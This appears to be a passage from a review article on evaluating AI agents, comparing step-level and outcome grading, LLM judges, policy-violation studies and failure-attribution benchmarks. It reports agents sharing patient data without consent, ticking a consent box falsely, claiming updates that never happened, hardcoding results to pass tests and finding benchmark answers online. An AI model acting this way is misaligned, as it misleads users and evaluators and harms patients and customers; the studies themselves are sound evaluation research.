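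The researchers measured agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They also tested LLM judges against the human labels using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The best judge overall was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

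| Label | Agreement between people (kappa) | Second person (macro-F1) | Best judge (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it had finished, but it was far worse on progress and feasibility. Its feasibility score of 61.9 was a modest improvement on the roughly 46 it would get by calling every subgoal feasible. No model or reasoning setting in the test scored above 67.5. Annotators considered the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, but the judge did so at only 5.1%. People also found progress and feasibility harder to label. An option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened menu, and a code change can add both a feature and a bug.

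Judging was cheap by comparison, at about $250 for one pass over all the tasks, or 82 cents per session. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $15 and scored 93.3 on completion, only a point lower, but just 52.8 on progress. A team can therefore use the cheaper judge to check which subgoals its agent completed, but still needs people to provide at least some of the labels for whether each click helped.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then used the best judge to compare agents. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on the original OSWorld. OSWorld has different and mostly shorter tasks and checks outcomes with code, so the lower figure doesn't show that step scoring is stricter. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%, but Opus 5 is not clearly behind it. Each model attempted each of the 305 tasks only once, and the margin of error on Opus 5's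 score is about 5 points.

The choice of aggregation changes which model comes first:

| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Luna completed a larger share of subgoals than any other model but fully completed fewer tasks than either Claude model. This would happen if Luna tended to miss one or two subgoals in a failed task, while the Claude models stopped early and missed many. A user who can finish the last part by hand might prefer Luna, and one who needs the whole task done might prefer Opus 4.8.

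The step data also show differences between agents with similar success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 fully completed 74.8% and 76.4% of tasks, but Sol took 4.9 steps per completed subgoal and Sonnet 5 took 9.9. When a subgoal was impossible, Sonnet 5 took an average of 40 steps on it, while Opus 5 stopped after about 10.

The data suggest that MiniMax M3, a weaker model, has trouble clicking accurately. Only 39% of its clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8, and its transcripts show it missing its target buttons. These rates rely on the judge's weak progress labels, so small differences between models mean little, but labelling errors probably don't explain a gap of more than 50 points.

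### How little 50 steps can show

OSWorld-Pro tested its judges against tens of thousands of human labels. For ClawTrack, released in July 2026, Wu and colleagues checked their judge on only 50 steps, two from each of 25 tasks. Three experts scored each step on the four qualities, which gave 200 pairs of human and machine scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' average was 0.91, and kappa was 0.85. When the judge and the experts disagreed, they differed by at most one level on the scoring scale 87% of the time.

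This is good evidence that the judge broadly follows the experts on typical steps, but the 200 pairs provide less information than 200 separate steps would, because scores from the same step or task tend to be correlated. The study is also too small for fine comparisons. The correlation was 0.92 for goal alignment and 0.89 for verification, which Wu and colleagues suggest is more subjective. But with 50 steps, the 95% intervals run from about 0.87 to 0.96 and from 0.81 to 0.93, so the difference could easily be chance. Each of the benchmark's eight fields contributed only about six steps, too few to tell whether the judge is worse at law than at retail.

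The biggest gap is that a small sample can miss rare mistakes. If a judge makes a certain kind of error on 2% of steps, a sample of 50 steps has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if the experts found no such errors in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 71% of 20-step sessions would contain at least one. These errors matter little when scores are averaged over many steps, but they matter a great deal when a single serious violation fails the whole session.

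## Whether a correct result shows that the steps were sound

The refund agent that skipped the eligibility check got full marks only because the order happened to be eligible. An agent that never checks eligibility will eventually refund an order that doesn't qualify, so a shop can trust its session scores only if agents rarely succeed this way. Several groups of researchers have re-examined sessions that a benchmark had marked as successful, looking for broken rules. The share of these sessions in which they found one ranged from about one in twenty to more than four in five.

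### Comparing what the agent did, said and saw

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It makes four comparisons between parts of a session that ought to agree:

- Policy against actions: the agent did only what the rules allow. Paying for the lamp without checking eligibility would fail.
- Policy against statements: what the agent told the customer about the rules is true. An agent that promises a 60-day return window fails, even if it handles the lamp correctly.
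- Claims against actions: if the agent says it has sent a refund, the transcript contains the refund call.
- Data against statements: the prices, dates and confirmation numbers in the agent's messages match what its tools returned.

Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. Each of the six checks gives a 0 or a 1, and the method multiplies these by the benchmark's own success score, so a single 0 disqualifies the session.

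Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 was the judge and received the policy, the correct result and the whole transcript.

| | Success rate | After disqualification | pass^4 | After disqualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
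| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. Counting violations lowers reliability even more, because a violation in any one of the four sessions disqualifies the task. It also changes the ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral drops from ahead of Kimi to behind it.

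In the airline successes, actions that broke policy made up only 24% to 35% of each model's violations. The rest were mainly false statements, such as Mistral's invented flight details and its arithmetic errors in refunds. It is reasonable to count these, since a customer who is told the wrong price has a real complaint. But the 78% figure does not mean that the agent bypassed a safeguard in 78% of its successes.

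The flags look sound, since the researchers read all 131 disqualified airline successes and upheld about 94% to 95% of the verdicts. That review didn't cover violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5, which came out best, also judged its own sessions, and any leniency there would have improved its result.

### Broken rules that hardly matter

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report a still higher share. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge from the transcript whether the agent followed them. They applied it to 424 sessions from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 of its sessions, and AgentPex found a violation in 48 of those (83%).

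The most common fault was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's policy forbids. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations counted for this model. GPT-4.1 did it 29 times and o4-mini never did, so the 83% is probably due in large part to one model's formatting habits. However, o4-mini was the only model that changed customers' accounts without first authenticating the customer. It did this seven times, and an airline would surely consider that worse than a badly formatted message.

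In one session, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and the agent cancelled them. AgentPex marked it down for the message format, for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense", and for not looking the bookings up again. The second lookup came from a plan that GPT-5 mini had predicted for the task. Rereading a record after changing it is good practice, but an evaluator who counts its absence as a violation is holding the agent to the judge's predicted plan as well as the airline's requirements.

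Sharma and colleagues report that Claude sometimes did simple sums in its messages when the policy required a calculator tool, and they ask whether this is a bug or a feature if the answer is right. They also checked 13 of the evaluation tool's flags by hand and found no false alarms, but with so few checks the false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

### When code checks each action as it happens

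A judge that reads the transcript afterwards has to work out what the agent knew and was allowed to do at every point. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) avoids much of that work by building the rules into the test environment. It has 47 simulated cases based on the work of patient advocates, who deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers to help patients get care. Expert advocates specified the required results and the forbidden actions for each case. Whenever the agent acts, a program checks whether the agent has the necessary permission, whether it has confirmed the facts it is relying on, and whether the case forbids the action.

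Fourteen models each attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 sessions. The agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 sessions, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28%). A permission was missing in 164 sessions, an action or message lacked evidence in 126, and the agent took a forbidden action in 88, with some sessions counted more than once. These faults are more serious than a message in the wrong format. Across all sessions, 82% of the permission failures involved consent, most often because an agent passed on a patient's information without it.

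The share of successes with a violation rose from 11% on light cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. In seven of the hard cases, agents reached the outcome 52 times and broke a rule every time, usually by missing the same permission. Without those seven, the share on hard cases would be about a third. That is still higher than on standard cases, but the increase reflects particular traps as well as general difficulty.

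In one of the traps, a patient wants a mobility scooter. Claude Opus 5 asked for and got consent to deal with the patient's primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form stating that the patient had reviewed how to revoke the consent, though it had never discussed this. Later it gave the patient's date of birth and member number to a wheelchair clinic, citing the same consent, which didn't cover that clinic. In all 16 sessions that reached the right outcome in this case, the form contained a false authorisation.

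When the same model worked on the same case, it took six more steps on average in successes where it broke a rule than in those where it didn't, which is evidence against the idea that agents break rules to save effort. Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 81.6% of its sessions, but it broke a rule in 36% of those successes. GPT-5.6 Terra completed fewer cases and broke a rule in only 14% of its successes.

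The 28% is probably the most reliable of these figures, because the verdicts come from fixed code. It can still be wrong, because a language model translates the agent's requests into operations before the code checks them, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure how accurately it did so in these sessions. They also left 134 rules of conduct ungraded because applying them takes judgement, and some of the "clean" successes may have broken those rules.

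### Answers that the agent looked up

A success can be misleading even if the agent broke none of the task's rules. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the transcripts for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. On two benchmarks of scientific computing, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

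The team found eight cases in the 1,634 transcripts it searched across three benchmarks, which would barely change an average. But finding a published answer is no evidence that the agent can do the research, since a new question has no published answer. Checking the final answer can't detect this, because the answer is correct. The evaluator has to read the log or keep the answers where the agent can't reach them.

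Reading the log only helps if it records what the agent did. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined the leaderboard's archive and found actions written by the grader in 68% of 2,334 airline records. The grader replays the reference actions in the agent's own environment to work out the correct final state, and the environment adds them to the same list as the agent's actions. In 58 records the agent had made no tool calls but the list contained the complete correct sequence, so a judge scoring the steps would have credited the agent with actions it never took.

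Some outcome scores were also wrong, because the grading code ran only when a conversation ended in certain ways. About half of one general-purpose agent's sessions went ungraded, and the archive stored them as failures. Grading them raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 43% on the tasks Liu examined. The maintainers confirmed both faults and added warnings to the leaderboard. Before comparing steps with outcomes, a team should confirm that every session was graded and that the log shows who wrote each line.

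### Why the shares differ so widely

The studies used different agents and tasks, which explains some of the spread. They also counted different things.

| Study | Successes examined | What counted as a violation | What gave the verdict | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 | any rule in the instructions, or a departure from a predicted plan | GPT-5 mini | 83% |
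| Cao and colleagues | six model and domain pairs | forbidden actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions | GPT-5 | 27% to 78% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 921 | missing permission or evidence, forbidden actions | code | 28% |

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench into coded rules, covering only actions that change the database, and applies them to sessions by a small open model. Among the successful sessions, 17 of 98 in airline (17%) and 52 of 239 in retail (22%) broke a rule. Reading one clause differently can halve the result, even with the same agent, tasks and grader.

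Both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change, and the coded rules treated each "yes" as confirming only one change. If one "yes" covers every change the agent has just announced, the counts fall to 9 and 24, or about 9% and 10%. These lower figures may be closer to what a shop cares about, since most people would accept a customer's "yes, do both". However, Yu and colleagues say the policy's wording supports the stricter reading.

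The choice of labeller matters as well. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on a sample of 160 calls, deliberately rich in suspected violations. The model and the code agreed on only 52% of them, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers then took the 77 disagreements back to the transcripts:

- In 30, the model had got a fact wrong. For example, it declared bookings made 23 hours earlier too old for a 24-hour cancellation window.
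- In 43, the two sides read the policy differently, mostly over what counts as confirmation.
- In 3, the code had missed a real violation, and one case stayed unresolved.

More careful labelling would fix the first and third groups. The second group is the largest, and only the policy's owner can settle it.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also compares two methods on the same sessions, this time including failed ones. An LLM judge flagged 9.7% of τ²-bench sessions by five Qwen models. Coded rules found forbidden calls that had changed the database in 28 sessions, about 2% of the total. The judge could consider rules that had not been coded, but it was itself one of the five models and could miss evidence, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 9.7%.

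### Writing the rule into the outcome check

People who score outcomes can reasonably reply that if a rule matters, breaking it should produce a bad result that the evaluator can test for. For example, if a policy forbids refunds to a new card, the evaluator can check where the money went instead of grading the steps.

A correct result is good evidence that an agent made no forbidden changes to a database. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, found coded violations in only 10 of 189 successful airline sessions run without a guard (5%), and attributes this to forbidden changes often failing the database check anyway. The earlier *NOMOS* experiment supports this explanation. When a program blocked forbidden calls, the agent's chance of succeeding in all three attempts at an airline task rose from 23% to 37%, so those calls must have been lowering its score.

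Yu also shows that the result depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, 71 of 570 successes contained a violation. But in 26 of the 71, the forbidden action was the change the user had asked for. In those cases the coded rule was wrong, and a team that added it to its outcome check would have marked good work as failed.

A correct result doesn't show that the steps were sound if the agent can break the policy without affecting the result. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 67% of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as procedural, and nearly all of those in retail and telecom. Procedural requirements include identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting confirmation. In telecom support, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, all without changing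 anything itself. If it skips the diagnosis and guesses correctly, the phone works and the database is the same as if it had followed the procedure.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 models ordinary office requests in business software but blocked every change they tried to make. The company's data were therefore identical at the end of every session, and a comparison of databases would give every session the same result. Code flagged suspect sessions and a person confirmed each one. Violations occurred in 918 of the 2,304 sessions that produced an answer. The most common, in 290 sessions, was a false claim about an action or a record. In a typical case, the system refused to update a patient's ticket and returned a message that nothing had changed, but the agent told the clinic that the update had gone through.

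Grading conduct alone would be no better. Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates in that experiment, but it did its task correctly in only 30 of 123 sessions.

Requiring the agent to record each permission could help an outcome check catch skipped ones, but the agent can record a permission that nobody gave. In the scooter case, the box on the consent form had a tick in it, but the patient had never been asked about what it certified. An evaluator has to read the conversation to find out whether anybody gave permission.

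Better test tasks are a more promising answer. Suppose 20 of 100 refund requests are for orders too old to return. An agent that never checks eligibility will refund all 20, and the ordinary outcome check will fail it on each one. The evaluator still can't tell which of the 80 successes were lucky, but skipping the eligibility check will lower the agent's total score. The same method can expose missing consent if some simulated customers would say no when asked. It helps little with detecting improper disclosures, because sending a patient's details to the wrong clinic does harm whatever happens afterwards.

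For the remaining rules, the evaluator has to look at the session itself. *τ²-Bench* lets task authors require particular tool calls and statements. These requirements are step checks, so the remaining disagreement is about which rules need one. *PolicyGuard* (2026) suggests a way to sort the rules. It separates airline rules that a program can check by reading a call's arguments from rules that depend on the dialogue or an earlier lookup. A shop could easily put the first kind into code and save its judges and reviewers for the second.

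### What would settle the question

No study has yet combined an agreed list of serious rules with labels that catch both missed violations and false alarms. In a decisive study, the policy's owner would rank the rules by seriousness and settle ambiguities, such as the scope of a "yes", before anyone saw a transcript. Two people would then label a random sample of successful sessions, which must include sessions that no automated grader flagged, without knowing what the graders had decided. With 300 successes from 300 different tasks and a violation rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 15%.

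The researchers would next strengthen the outcome checks as far as they could, add tasks in which each skipped step leads to a wrong result, and count the serious violations that the checks still missed. If there were almost none, a team could rely on outcomes and read transcripts mainly to fix its agent. If agents still shared records without consent in sessions that passed every check, it would be unsafe to drop the step checks for the consent rule, however much the outcome score improved.

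## Whether automated graders can find the faulty step

Step scores help a team repair its agent only if someone can tell which step went wrong. An automated grader has to recognize that a session contains a fault (*detection*) and name the step that caused the failure (*attribution*). Current graders can be good at detection in short sessions, but attribution is still unreliable, especially in long ones.

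### Detecting that something went wrong

A judge's *recall* is the share of faulty sessions that it flags. A judge can get perfect recall by flagging everything, so the figure means little without its flag rate on good sessions. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures both on matched pairs of sessions. A scripted agent correctly handles requests at a simulated support desk in six steps. A program then changes one step and reruns the calls, a technique called fault injection. Each faulty session therefore has a clean original that differs only in the fault and its effects.

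The test has 100 clean sessions and 50 sessions for each of six kinds of fault. One kind is a refund without the eligibility check, as in the skipped-check session. In four of the six kinds, the agent's final reply is unchanged from the original.

One judge, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, received only the customer's request and the final reply. This text was exactly the same for each faulty session and its clean original, so the judge can't have detected the faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the sessions with those four faults, depending on the kind, because its flags depended on the type of request. Among clean sessions, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds (76%) and none of 50 sessions in which the agent rightly refused a refund and passed the case on.

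Mohammadi corrects for this by subtracting one flag rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty sessions flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the four faults that left the reply unchanged, the result is zero. Over all six kinds, recall and paired discrimination rank the judges very differently:

| Judge | Faulty sessions flagged (recall) | Clean sessions flagged | Paired discrimination |
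|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

The judge with the highest recall is useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 sessions. The last column compares each faulty session with its own original. It doesn't equal the difference between the other two columns because many of the faults were in refunds, which the reply-only judge often flagged anyway.

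The 14B judge that checked every step caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, and it raised no false alarms in 100 clean sessions. With so few clean sessions, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real sessions contained a fault, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong. The judge also rarely checked the reply against the evidence. In 50 sessions, the agent ended with an invented promise in one of four wordings, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught one wording every time, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 sessions.

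Injected faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. When Mohammadi let the Qwen model run the support desk itself, coded checks found faults in 13 of 60 sessions, and all 13 had ended too early. A rerun of the step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 injected early stops. The paired test is therefore better for rejecting a bad judge than for predicting how many real faults a good one will catch.

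### Defining the step to blame

The step-checking judge also identified the right step for every fault it caught, except where the agent had stopped early and the fault was a missing action. This task was fairly easy because each session had six steps and one fault. In a long failed session, several steps may be wrong, and some of them may not matter.

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed session, replace one wrong step with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust. If the session would now succeed, the step was decisive. If this is true of several steps, the earliest counts:

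decisive step = the earliest step t such that correcting t turns failure into success

In the wrong-figure session, the decisive step is the payment call, because every step before it was correct. If the agent had instead computed $80 at the fourth step, told the customer $80 and then paid it, the decisive step would be the calculation, even though the payment came two steps later.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed sessions in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. For 126 of them, software assembled a new team for each question, and these "algorithm-generated" sessions average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and average 52 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the sessions. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun the sessions, so the labels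 rest on their judgement of what a correction would have done.

In 2025 the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time, but the exact step only 14.2% of the time. On the hand-crafted sessions, no method identified the faulty step more than 8.8% of the time.

### From 14% to about half

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) made a large advance by tracing how errors spread from step to step. A model first describes how the task ought to go, without seeing the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's mistakes don't influence the description. The model then looks for steps that depart from this description and works out which later steps relied on them. It drops candidates whose effects the agent corrected or never used. For each remaining candidate, it judges whether fixing the step would have produced the right answer. *FALAT*'s best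 results were 46.0% on algorithm-generated sessions and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones.

Four papers from October and November 2026 report further results on Who&When:

- Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, score steps from a small model's internal activity instead of asking it for an answer.
- Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, include a test of leading models with an ordinary prompt.
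- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, map which steps used the results of earlier ones and trace errors along those links.
- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, work backwards from the final result and show the model mainly the steps that fed into it.

| Exact step named | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi and colleagues (FALAT) | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
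| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model with an ordinary prompt | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | – |
| Deng and colleagues (DeFA) | – | – | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues (CoLFA), with GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% |

DeFA has the highest accuracy on the whole dataset, at 52.7%. It traces the links between errors, and when Deng and colleagues withheld those links but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

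Better models probably explain part of the progress too, because GPT-5.6 Terra beat FALAT's score on algorithm-generated sessions with only an ordinary prompt. Small differences in the table mean little, however, because some graders received the correct answer to the research question and others did not. Opus 4.8's 39.3% also appears to be 11 of only 28 sessions, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points.

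Accuracy drops sharply in longer sessions. DeFA identified the right step in only 17.2% of sessions with 33 to 130 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed sessions, averaging 156 steps, from tasks such as coding, travel planning and web browsing. A median of 48 steps followed the decisive one. FALAT scored 2.8% on these sessions, compared with at least 30% on Who&When with the same model. The paper's own method reached 24.1%, and CoLFA later reached 23.6%. The tasks differ from those in Who&When, so length may not explain the whole drop. Both of the higher scores come from inexpensive "Flash" models, so a stronger model might do better.

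Real failures also seem to be harder to trace than artificial ones. Deng and colleagues tested DeFA on 300 sessions from *Who&When Pro*, a dataset made by injecting faults, and it named the right step in 80.3% of them. Even a single ordinary prompt scored 69.7% there, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. The artificial sessions are shorter, which accounts for some of the gap, but a team shouldn't expect a score on injected faults to carry over to its own logs.

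### Why graders blame later steps

An early mistake is often harder to spot than the problems it causes. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a session in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and then spent many steps trying to recover. A grader that scores each step separately tends to pick one of the failed recovery attempts as the faulty step, because those attempts show more obvious signs of trouble than the click.

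The method corrects for this by passing part of each later step's suspicion score back to the steps it relied on. It measures reliance by the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text affects the processing of another. If several suspicious steps rely heavily on the click at step 12, the click's score rises.

Some small models seem to hold more information about the faulty step than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, using sessions with known faults. On other algorithm-generated sessions, the classifier picked the right step 47.6% of the time, compared with at most 14.3% when the researchers asked the model directly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had none. The researchers tested only open models of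 up to 7 billion parameters.

Who&When may also reward graders for naming the wrong cause of a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched its raw logs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted sessions had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the coordinating agent for 4 of these 25 failures and another agent for the other 21. An agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but a grader that correctly identified the crash as the cause would get no credit. Scores on the hand-crafted sessions are therefore less trustworthy than scores on the rest.

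### When there is no single culprit

All of these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 sessions. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas about how the agents should have worked. For example, one might think that the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, while another would accept writing code first.

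Their benchmark, *MP-Bench*, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them as faulty, and compares this ranking with one built from several runs of a model. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short, automatically generated sessions and 0.44 on long, hand-crafted ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by accepting only one answer. The scores support this for short sessions, but 0.44 on long ones is still far from a perfect score.

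Part of the experts' disagreement may also come from the instructions, which deliberately gave no guidance on what should count. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition, and its annotators agreed fairly well on the step before any discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (0 and 1 mean the same as for kappa). But a strict definition doesn't remove all the ambiguity. LongRCA Bench also has detailed rules, yet two annotators of the same session chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, so the final labels are better than a single annotator's. Even so, a grader that scores 24% is attempting a task on which people often disagree.

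The definitions can also point to different steps. Suppose one agent calculates a refund as $80 and a second agent, meant to check the figure, approves it. Under the Who&When definition, the calculation is decisive because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point where failure became inevitable. They would blame the approval, because until then the checker could still have prevented the failure. A developer could reasonably fix either agent, and might want to fix both.

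A ranked list of suspected steps suits such cases better than a single answer. In a study by In and colleagues, combining models from different companies improved the ranking. Three models run once each scored up to 0.50 on hand-crafted sessions, while the best single model scored 0.44 when run three times. Steps that several models flag are a sensible place to start reading.

### What the grader can see

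Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full prompt it received. If an agent ignores a fact, the log may not show whether the agent ever saw it. After re-examining the dataset, Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be attributed reliably from the outputs alone.

They built a benchmark of 220 failed sessions, *TraceElephant*, that also records the input to every model call and the system's configuration. They then removed information to see how much it mattered. A grader that could look up parts of the log as needed had the following results:

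| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Better logs raised step accuracy by 13 points with no change to the grader. For teams that run their own agents, saving every prompt is probably an easier improvement than a more elaborate attribution method. Step accuracy with full logs fell from 30% to 26% when the grader didn't have the correct answer to the task, so attribution will tend to be harder on live sessions, where that answer is usually unknown.

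### How accurate a grader needs to be

None of this work establishes a minimum accuracy for a useful grader, and the answer depends on what the developer does with the result.

If the developer will read the transcript anyway, an approximate location may be enough. In a session of 156 steps, a guess within five steps of the fault cuts the initial reading to eleven steps. The best method in LongRCA Bench was that close 37.4% of the time, so the developer would still look in the wrong place in most sessions. Approximate locations are much less useful in short sessions. An ordinary prompt came within three steps of the faulty step in 68.5% of Who&When sessions, but that range can cover most of a nine-step session.

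A team may instead want to know which part of its agent causes the most failures. Suppose the refund agent fails 30 tasks because its order search can't find the orders, and the grader correctly picks that step in 15 of them. If its other 15 answers are spread evenly over the remaining five steps, each gets three and the search stands out. But if the grader picks the payment call in all 15, because that is where the failure becomes visible, the two steps tie and the team may repair the wrong one. Graders' tendency to pick later steps makes this a real risk. Before relying on such counts, a team should label a few dozen failures by hand and check which steps the grader wrongly picks, as well as how often it is wrong.

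Imperfect diagnoses can still help improve agents automatically. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a program that rewrites an agent's instructions after studying its sessions. They used two models, each with two sets of starting instructions, and tested the results on 100 new spreadsheet tasks. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's original method of analysing failures, and the largest gain was from 63% to 78%. DeFA also explains each failure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the exact step.

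### Replaying a session from the corrected step

A team with a resettable test environment can check whether a step was decisive by correcting it and letting the agent continue from there. For the wrong-figure session, the team would restore the database and the conversation to the moment before the payment, change $80 to $72 and let the agent continue. If the refund is then correct, the diagnosis was right. If the grader had blamed the order search instead, the team would have learned, before changing the agent, that correcting that step did not help.

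One successful replay is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try without it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, agents that restarted after their own mistakes recovered in nearly a quarter of cases. The team therefore needs a comparison like Mohammadi's, between replays with the correction and replays from the same point without it. If 9 of 10 corrected replays succeed and only 3 of 10 uncorrected ones do, the correction probably made the difference. Replays can also help when experts disagree about which step was at fault. If correcting either of two steps makes the session succeed, the developer can choose the easier repair.

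So far, replay has improved attribution only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their grader rerun sessions to check whether the steps it had flagged were at fault, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more sessions out of 220. The grader mostly replayed single steps, and a replay can confirm only a step that the grader has already flagged. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps that CoLFA identifies would make the failed sessions succeed.

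Restarting the agent from an earlier point without correcting anything is a weaker remedy. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restarted agent would have repeated it. Someone therefore has to write a corrected plan or instruction and include it in the replay. Testing three suspected steps, with ten corrected and ten uncorrected replays for each, takes 60 sessions. A team would probably reserve that effort for failures that keep coming back or cost a lot of money.

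## The cases for human and for automated graders

Researchers have mostly measured automated graders against human labels, even where the labellers disagreed with each other. That makes sense because only people can decide what a good session is, but having them grade every session is too slow and expensive.

### What people contribute

The team has to decide what counts as good service, because an automated grader can't decide for it. One shop might want its refund agent to offer store credit before returning the money, while another might consider that pushy. Anthropic suggests that a task is ready for use when two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. If they wouldn't, the team hasn't finished deciding what it wants.

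People also notice faults that nobody thought to check for. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grading rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. The coded checks were running as written, so rerunning them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

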